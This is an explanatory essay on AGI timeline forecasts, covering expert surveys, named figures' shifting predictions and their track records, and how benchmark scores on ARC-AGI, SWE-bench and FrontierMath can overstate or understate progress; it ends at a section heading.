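The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers new questions every month. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have scored unusually well on past forecasts but usually aren't AI specialists. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can tell whether they have changed their minds, while AI Impacts has to compare different samples.

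Forecasters can react very differently to the same nine months of AI progress. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. The experts' average barely moved, from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by that much.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI. Its definition, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires a commercially available system that

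- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical;
- does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

That is demanding, because failing in one occupation is enough to fail altogether. A footnote to the same post instead describes it as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher level of performance but doesn't mention every occupation.

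The main definition is still easier to meet than HLMI in most respects, because it excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person. But the panel's dates are later than the AI Impacts date of 2042. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

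A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 would leave out the "if". The year 2050 divides only the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees before 2100:

chance by 2050 = 80% × 50% = 40%

The overall chance reaches 50% when 62.5% of those cases have happened, because 80% × 62.5% is 50%. That point is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. The same multiplication gives a 20% chance by 2039. Hassabis is much more confident than that.

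This calculation is approximate because it multiplies the median answers to two questions, and those medians may come from different people. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 20% and 90% chance respectively of arriving by 2050. The medians are again 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 16% and 86%, with a median of 30%. To find that median, the institute would need to multiply each person's answers first. The date of 2057 also assumes that the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065.

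The panel was also forecasting when panellists would agree that AGI had arrived, which may not be the year it arrives. Panellists might take several years to accept that a system meets all the criteria, especially if nobody has tested it in every occupation. They could also be too easily impressed and agree too early.

The institute misreported the answers to an earlier question about what panellists would think. Its 2025 survey of the panel described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best description. The institute reported the answers as probabilities, so a forecast that 23% of panellists would choose a scenario became a 23% chance of that scenario. These are different, because someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress would also be certain that the majority wouldn't. *A major flaw in the Forecasting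 Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question about AGI doesn't have this flaw, because it asks for the probability that more than half will agree.

Medians also don't show how much panellists disagree. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard mathematical problems. About a quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such disagreement accounts for roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. So even if every expert adopted the median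 view, a wide range of outcomes would remain.

### Whether AGI needs a breakthrough

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents, 76% of whom thought scaling up present methods was unlikely to be enough to produce AGI. Ng's doubts about scaling are therefore common in the field. But this result doesn't estimate when better methods will arrive, so it doesn't show that other researchers share his date.

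In a small survey from October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers about both methods and dates for AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results in Romanian. Of these researchers, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. But 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

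At least 18% of the researchers must have given both answers, because 66% and 52.4% add up to more than 100%. People who think AGI already exists can hardly think it still needs a breakthrough, so most of that 18% must expect both the breakthrough and AGI within five years. With only 103 respondents, the percentages could easily be off by ten points, and the survey's definition of AGI requires only that it perform a wide range of tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Still, the survey is direct evidence that researchers can believe AGI needs a breakthrough without believing it is decades away.

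### How accurate these groups have been

Some of these groups' shorter-term forecasts can already be checked, unlike their forecasts for 2050. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a tournament the institute ran in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

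An event with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve, but the 2026 panel also seems to have expected too little progress. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened, the longest recorded by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. A further improvement of about 13% in the rest of 2026 would pass both medians.

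The panel's longer forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Eight hours is fewer than one and a half doublings from Mythos's level, so if AI got there only in 2030, each doubling would take roughly three years. The superforecasters' median was 2028. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

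Averaging many forecasts doesn't correct the error when almost everyone underestimates the same thing. A crowd can be more accurate than most of its members when some guess too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel out. But the experts, the superforecasters and the general public all had medians between 3 and 3.5 hours.

The AI Impacts surveys show that researchers don't always underestimate AI progress. Of the 18 tasks they forecast in 2016, 15 had later expected dates in subsequent surveys. This is partly the same effect that pushed back Metaculus's date for weakly general AI, since a forecast has to move later when the event doesn't happen. The forecasts are also hard to score because the survey team kept asking about tasks even if it thought AI could already do them. Respondents also seem to have misjudged which abilities would come first. In 2023, they expected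 AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. The Olympiad gold came less than two years after that survey, which makes such a long delay for mathematics look doubtful.

The repeated shifts in the HLMI date are another sign that researchers expected too little progress. Forecasters who can tell that next year's news will probably make them expect HLMI sooner should already expect it sooner. Their revisions should therefore be about as likely to move the date earlier as later, apart from a slow drift later while HLMI fails to arrive. Instead, the HLMI date has moved earlier in every survey since the first. But that is only three revisions, one of them by a single year, and the FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 before it moved earlier.

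The panel's errors on benchmarks may mean that its AGI date is too late, depending on what stands between present AI and AGI. The experts' conditional median of 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. Suppose they expected progress on benchmarks at half the true speed. If AGI requires only more of the same progress, the wait falls to 12 years and the date becomes 2038. If half of the 24 years was for that progress and half for a separate discovery, only the first half shrinks, and the date becomes 2044. If the whole wait is for the discovery, as someone with Ng's view of scaling might argue, the date remains 2050, unless better AI speeds up the search. An expert who badly underestimated the Olympiad result should probably expect AGI somewhat sooner, but how much sooner depends on how much of the remaining distance they think benchmarks measure.

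## Dates given by named experts, and how they have moved

Early in 2025, Demis Hassabis said AGI was probably three to five years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026). A year later he said five to ten years, and in August 2026 he said two to three. Many other forecasters also shifted to later dates during 2025 and then to earlier ones during 2026.

The table gives recent statements by ten people, with phrases like "in five years" converted into calendar dates. The conversion shows when a forecast has moved, since someone who says "five years" every year is predicting a date one year later each time.

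| Person | Date of statement | When | What he expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | December 2026 | No date for AGI | Faster progress in 2027 than in 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | By January 2028 | "Nobel-level" research in several sciences |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Mid-2028 (median), slightly earlier since | The Automated Coder |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | August 2028 to August 2029 | AI with all human cognitive abilities |
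| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Summer 2026 | About 2030 | A superhuman coder, slightly harder to reach than the Automated Coder |
| Gary Marcus, critic of LLMs | May 2026 | Not this decade | The same as Hassabis |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | August 2025 | 2030 to 2045 | AGI, which he usually describes as AI smarter than people |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | October 2025 | About 2035 | Agents that can work like an employee or an intern |
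| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | January 2026 | Never, by way of LLMs | Human-level intelligence |
| Andrew Ng | August 2026 | "Decades" | AI that can do any intellectual task a human can |

Most of the early dates are for something narrower than AGI as Hassabis and Ng define it. For example, an AI could do Nobel-level research and still be unable to run a shop. Kahn reported that Amodei told his audience at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, so people can check that claim in January 2027.

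Three statements by Altman are harder to check because none gives a date for AGI. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. In July 2026 he claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The word usually means the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. In December he said that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

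News reports are a poor guide to Kokotajlo's dates. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. But he had since moved his forecasts to earlier dates, in April and again in the summer. The starting date of 2027 is also misleading. Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the timeline in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing the scenario. By the time they published it, their medians were already later than 2027.

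Lifland is more cautious. Around the time of the scenario, his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. In the AI Futures Project's summer update, he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate.

The group also clarified in that update that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2029 on that assumption, but thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond 2029. Her overall estimate for AGI by 2029 is then 70% × 50%, or 35%. A reader who overlooks the assumption will think she expects AGI sooner than she does.

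### Whether Hassabis changed his mind or his definition

Marcus noticed that two of Hassabis's forecasts from 2026 didn't match. In January, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, which means 2031 to 2036. In May, at Stanford, he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus agreed with the January forecast.

A forecaster's date can move earlier because he expects faster progress or because he now requires less of a system before calling it AGI. In January, Hassabis's requirements included new theories of physics, new genres of art and physical intelligence. Marcus quotes no definition from May. In August, Hassabis still described AGI as having the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He also proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind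 Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, so he still seems to require scientific creativity. He may have dropped the physical requirement, since Mint's account of his definition doesn't mention physical skill. Dropping it could shorten a forecast a lot if the forecaster expects robotics to arrive last.

Some of the difference between Hassabis's January and May estimates may come from imprecise wording. At Davos, he also gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, according to Kahn. That puts his median at about 2030, which matches the year he named in May but falls before the start of his five-to-ten-year range.

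In February he told a summit in India that AGI was maybe five to eight years away, though the Hindustan Times headline, *Artificial general intelligence may be just 5 to 7 years away*, put the upper end at seven. The newspaper also reports that he said AI at the level of a PhD student was probably more than a decade away. If it reported both remarks correctly, the two estimates can't both be right, because an AI with every human cognitive ability could do a PhD student's work.

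The August forecast does look like a change of mind. Hassabis told his interviewer, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." But the abilities he considered missing had hardly changed between January and April. In January he listed learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning. In April, according to Tom's Guide, he still named continual learning, memory and reasoning. He seems to have become more confident that researchers would soon fill these gaps, partly because of progress with agents.

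In calendar dates, his latest estimate is close to his first. Three to five years from January 2025 is 2028 to 2030, and two to three years from August 2026 is August 2028 to August 2029.

### Why dates moved later in 2025

Hassabis made his early-2025 forecast when people were excited about o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models. Around the same time, Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years. Metaculus's forecasters expected general AI in July 2031, but moved the date to November 2033 over the following year.

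Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the biggest disappointment was that training models to reason about mathematics and code didn't carry over to messier work. Many people had hoped it would. An earlier kind of training, which taught models to follow instructions, had carried over to almost everything users asked for. But reasoning models that could solve hard mathematical problems still couldn't reliably book a flight. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his own timeline, because he had seen such spillover as one possible route to very fast progress.

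Analysts also came to believe that more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from letting them think for longer. There were enough chips to go from no thinking time to one minute, but not to give every question ten minutes or a hundred. If so, much of the progress of 2024 and 2025 was a one-off gain. The AI 2027 group also realised that its first forecasting model had left out how much harder AI research gets as researchers use up the easy ideas. Correcting this moved its dates one to two years later.

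Other reasons were worries from before 2025 that people had started to take more seriously. AI models still didn't learn on the job, and they impressed people in demonstrations much more than they changed workplaces. 80,000 Hours says it is unsure that its explanation of the shift is right, and points out that the companies have repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains.

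### Why dates moved earlier in 2026

Opinion shifted in December 2025, when programmers began using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for long projects. Karpathy is the best-known example. Two months earlier, he had said that agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). In December, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

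Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls this a complete reversal, which it was for coding agents. But Karpathy's estimate of a decade was for agents that could replace an employee, and his reasons included that agents couldn't remember what people tell them or use a computer properly. An agent that writes excellent code could still have both problems. Karpathy's December comments are a good reason to expect him to name an earlier date, but he didn't name one in them.

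Wiblin reviewed the year's main evidence in a podcast recorded in July, and found most of it less decisive than it first looked. Anthropic's revenue, for instance, had grown at an annualised rate of 8,400% over five and a half months. At that rate, the company would earn as much as the entire world economy in early 2028, so growth has to slow a great deal. The revenue does show that businesses find AI useful, which some people still doubted.

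Progress seemed to speed up with Anthropic's Mythos model, which made about six months of normal progress in three on an index that combines many benchmarks. It returned to the old pace with the model's successor two months later. Wiblin suspects that Mythos jumped ahead because it was unusually big, perhaps five times the size of the previous model, though two models are too few to be sure. If he is right, another jump should come whenever a company trains a much bigger model, with ordinary progress in between.

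Anthropic also reported that Claude was helping build its successors. Claude wrote 80% of the company's merged code, and each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. In 64% of cases in one experiment, Mythos suggested a better research direction than the one Anthropic's researchers had taken. But Anthropic had picked cases where the researchers thought they had gone wrong. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, AI's idea was better only 20% of the time. Other AIs judged which idea was better.

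Wiblin was less impressed by AI's attempts to run businesses. The company Andon Labs put AI managers in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's manager dealt with Swedish bureaucracy and hired two baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the losses alone are weak evidence that the AI managed badly. The shop's manager handled daily operations decently but largely neglected long-term strategy, which is a bigger problem for the forecast that AI will soon take over whole jobs.

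One of Wiblin's own reasons for pessimism also proved weaker than he thought. In January he had argued that long thinking was making AI too expensive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then found that the AI's costs stayed at around 3% of a human's even as software tasks got longer. So some of the shortening in 2026 corrected a mistake that had lengthened timelines in 2025.

Wiblin moved his dates about a year earlier, which he thinks is typical of people who follow the evidence closely. He considers full automation of AI research plausible in 2028, but still sees a real chance that the transition will last into the mid-2030s.

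His account suggests that fairly little of this was new. The best models had been improving two to three times as fast since September 2024 as before, and the pace was about the same when people lost faith in late 2025 as when they regained it. Wiblin knew of no progress on continual learning that could explain why agents suddenly became useful. More computing power and training had made each step reliable enough for agents to complete long tasks.

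People moved their dates earlier again in November 2026, after METR published a report from inside Anthropic. The AI Futures Project released another update. Zvi agreed with the direction but thought much of the movement was people "fixing their failure to update previously" and that some were overreacting. Unlike the project, he put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at under 50%.

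### How earlier predictions turned out

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied predictions like his in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these 95 to a single year and measured how far away that year was when the person made the prediction.

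More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years ahead. The experts' predictions looked much like non-experts' predictions and like predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also found no evidence for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

Predictions that always put AI twenty years away can be reasonable, though people usually take them as evidence that experts know no more than anyone else. Someone who thinks AGI depends on a discovery that is equally likely every year should expect the same wait in 2000 as in 1970, if nobody has made the discovery by then. The collected predictions were also public statements by people who chose to make them, so they may not represent what most researchers believed. AI Impacts reanalysed the data and found that researchers working specifically on AGI expected it earlier than other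 AI researchers did, a difference that treating all experts as one group had hidden.

Today's forecasts also don't fit the old pattern well. Of the dates in the table, only the later part of Hinton's range is clearly 15 to 25 years ahead. Hassabis and Amodei have made predictions that could prove wrong within a few years.

Hinton has already had one famous forecast fail. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better than they were at reading scans within five years, or possibly ten. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients, so even an AI that read every scan perfectly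 would do only part of their job. It is also easy to mistake part of a job for the whole when judging today's coding agents.

Amodei's record is better, though he was also too early. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, the figure was 80% at his company, Anthropic, which probably uses AI for coding more than most companies do.

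Sceptics have made bad predictions as well. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, but it took 19. In early 2022, LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT could correctly answer a question about this. LeCun had chosen the example to show what such models would never learn, though he may still be right that LLMs understand the physical world poorly.

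These failures are too few for a fair comparison of the two sides, and people remember the most embarrassing ones. A better test is to write down many detailed predictions in advance and grade them all, as the AI 2027 group has tried to do. In the summer of 2026, it estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in its scenario. At 75%, the Automated Coder, which the scenario puts at the start of 2027, would arrive about seven months later:

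2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/0.75 ≈ 2027.6

The group wrongly predicted, among other things, that China would merge its AI projects by the middle of 2026. It also graded its own predictions, and some of its estimates, such as how much AI speeds up research, are partly guesswork. Still, its scenario, which many people considered absurd in April 2025, was more accurate over its first year than a forecast of little progress would have been.

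### Incentives and selection

Almost everyone in the table benefits from being believed. Altman and Amodei need investors to pay for enormous data centres. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to LLMs, so he gains if investors think LLMs are a dead end. Ng has interests of his own, and Marcus's reputation depends on his criticism of LLMs.

It is much harder to show that these incentives changed anyone's date. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. That is evidence about his tone, though it is also a reason to wonder about his dates. But he worked for Google throughout 2025 and 2026, and his forecast still moved later and then earlier. A constant incentive might make all his dates too early, but it can't easily explain shifts in both directions.

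Kokotajlo's forecast is evidence that people can expect AGI soon without a financial incentive to do so. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing shares worth about $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. The newspaper reports that he now gives about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029. He has a different incentive, since a frightening scenario made his group famous, but the group has also published updates that moved its dates later.

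People's beliefs about AGI also affect where they work. Hassabis had dreamed of building such a machine since he was a boy, and he probably wouldn't have founded DeepMind if he had thought it impossible. LeCun says that his doubts about LLMs made him unpopular at Meta and that the company's focus on them contributed to his leaving. If sceptics tend to leave companies that build LLMs, the people who remain will expect AGI sooner on average, even if nobody changes their mind. This could explain why AI Impacts found that AGI researchers gave earlier dates. But those researchers may also know more about how close AGI is, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

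The media also filter forecasts, since AGI in three years makes a better headline than AGI sometime this century. AI Impacts compared public predictions with survey answers and estimated that the public ones were earlier by less than a decade at the median. A bias of that size could easily turn a ten-year forecast into a three-year one, but it couldn't explain the whole gap between Hassabis and Ng.

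Journalists also like stories about AI failing. In late 2025, many in the media and academia treated GPT-5 as proof that progress had nearly stopped, although the model was on the existing trend. Voss's headline presented a nine-month-old delay in Kokotajlo's forecast as news, after Kokotajlo had already reversed much of it.

Small changes in a forecast often don't need an explanation. One commenter on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. He then looked at his numbers more carefully, moved his dates slightly later and found he was close to Lifland on both milestones. He added that his views evidently weren't very stable.

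## What a year's gain on a test shows

Forecasters often revise their AGI dates when a new model's benchmark scores come out. But a gain of 20 points can reflect a lot of progress or very little, depending on how hard the test is for the model. It can also come from better test software, leaked answers or corrected mistakes in the questions.

### Why scores follow an S-shape

Researchers in educational testing use a simple formula for the chance that someone answers a question correctly:

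chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and e is about 2.718. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose that every year an AI gains one unit of ability and takes the same two tests. Every question has a difficulty of 3 on the first test and 7 on the second.

| Year | Ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
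|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 26.9% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 6 | 6 | 95.3% | 26.9% |
| 7 | 7 | 98.2% | 50% |

The AI improves at the same rate throughout, but its score on each test rises unevenly. Between years 2 and 3, it gains 23 points on the easier test and about one on the harder test. Between years 6 and 7, it gains three points on the easier test and 23 on the harder one. Someone who followed only the easier test would think that progress took off and then almost stopped, while someone who followed only the harder one would think that nothing happened for years before a sudden breakthrough.

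Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which spreads the curve over a wider range of ability and can leave a flat section in the middle. If half the questions have a difficulty of 2 and the other half 10, the score rises quickly to nearly 50%, gains only four points while ability goes from 5 to 7, and then rises quickly again. So when scores stall, the test may have no questions near the system's current ability.

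We can also run the formula backwards to turn a score into a level of ability:

ability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score))

This works badly for scores near the maximum. On a test with 100 questions, going from 50 right answers to 51 is a gain of 0.04 units, but going from 98 to 99 is a gain of 0.7, so one lucky guess or faulty question matters almost 18 times as much at the top as in the middle. A saturated benchmark, one where the top scores are near the maximum, is therefore a poor way to tell the best models apart.

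### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Each puzzle in the first version of François Chollet's ARC-AGI, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old solutions doesn't help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

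The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through huge numbers of possible rules. In 2024 the best competitor reached 53.5%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 did very well soon afterwards. In March 2025 the foundation released a second version, whose puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each.

In May 2025, the best AI systems scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and the company Poetiq scored 54% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro by spending $30 per puzzle on repeated attempts to improve each answer. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 95%, according to the table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

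AI therefore went from almost the bottom of the test to almost the top in 16 months. But in March 2026, in the middle of this rise, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, and the best models scored under 1%. The models hadn't become worse, but the foundation had replaced a test on which their scores were in the steep part of the S-shape with one on which they were still at the bottom.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares, has a few possible actions, and must discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how the player's number of actions compares with the number people take, so a program that tries everything until something works scores badly.

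OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it scores each level against the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so a typical player who gets stuck on some levels falls well short of 100%. With scores under 1% in March, the models were still far behind people, but the gap to the average tester was about 48 points rather than 100.

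### Two scores on the same day

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize reported two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model and the games were the same, but the software connecting them, called a harness, was different.

A model playing a long game produces a lot of private reasoning before each move. ARC Prize's standard harness doesn't keep this reasoning between moves, though the model can write notes for itself and keep those. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. Astra scored 99.9% this way, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000.

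OpenAI had already found in July that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again before every move, and that the harness deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Memory mattered more than thinking time. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% on OpenAI's harness, compared with 62.7% with maximum reasoning on the standard one. On the standard harness, it also did better with reasoning off (35.2%) than with a little reasoning (17.5%). ARC Prize doesn't explain this result, but perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into notes, which the harness keeps.

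The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely shared figures were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. OpenAI's launch table also lists them side by side, with a footnote about the harness. But Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The gain from one model to the next was therefore about 55 points, and the other 37 came from changing the harness.

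The standard score is the better measure of a year's progress because both models took the test under the same conditions. I'd give more weight to the 99.9% when judging what Astra can do, because human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move, and people who use Astra in OpenAI's products get the same memory features. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness too. That is reasonable, but the standard harness is a harder condition than the human players faced.

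Before releasing the games, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won. But with OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It learned unfamiliar games with less practice than people needed. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

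Astra's gains over Sol were very different on the two newest versions of the test. On ARC-AGI-2, Sol scored 92.5% and Astra 95%, a gain of only 2.5 points, partly because Sol had little room to improve. But the S-shape can't be the whole explanation, because the formula gives a gain of 0.4 units on ARC-AGI-2 and about 3 on ARC-AGI-3. The formula fits ARC-AGI-3 only loosely, since that test's score measures efficiency. Still, Astra probably improved much more at exploring and learning a game than at solving a puzzle on a page.

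### Practice, leaked answers and faulty questions

Training on ARC-AGI material may also explain part of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning used the correct colours for the numbers in the puzzles, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. The instructions gave only the numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. The model's training data evidently included a lot of ARC-AGI material.

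The foundation keeps its official test puzzles private, so this doesn't mean the model had seen the answers. But *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could get around that protection. A model invents new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the correct ones. After millions of puzzles, very little in the private set would be unfamiliar to it. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not the developers intended it.

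A model trained this way is good at ARC-AGI puzzles, but its score is much weaker evidence of how well it would handle a kind of problem it hadn't practised. Chollet designed the puzzles to measure that ability.

One way to find out how much of a gain is real is to test models on new questions. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%, but information about the flaws might have been in both models' training data. So OpenAI built another version from flaws that appeared between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39% and Sol's to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't prove that either model had memorised anything. But Astra still scored higher, which suggests that most of its advantage was real.

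Faulty grading can hide progress. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software, and automatic tests check whether the AI's changes to the code work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%.

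The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original programmer's solution might pass even a flawed test, because the test accepts that solution. So above a certain point, a higher score could reflect better memory instead of better programming. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

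Epoch had similar trouble with its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). About 14 months later, Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

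But Epoch had changed the test in the meantime. In June 2026 it published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems instead of 50, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-5.5 had scored 35.4% on the original version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, while its successor Sol scored 83% on the corrected one. The corrections may account for some of that difference. For example, if the answer key were wrong for 20 of the original 50 problems, a model that solved 15 of the other 30 would score 30%. If Epoch then removed the 20 bad problems, the same model would score 50%.

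The corrections can't explain most of the rise since 2025, though. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would have scored only about 9% on the rest.

New mathematical results are better protected against leaks, because nobody had the answers beforehand. For over a decade, the best result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and OpenAI says Astra then helped lower it to 186. Astra can't have memorised that proof, but OpenAI chose which results to announce, and there is no obvious way to compare the size of this advance with that of whatever AI proves next year.

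### The Epoch Capabilities Index

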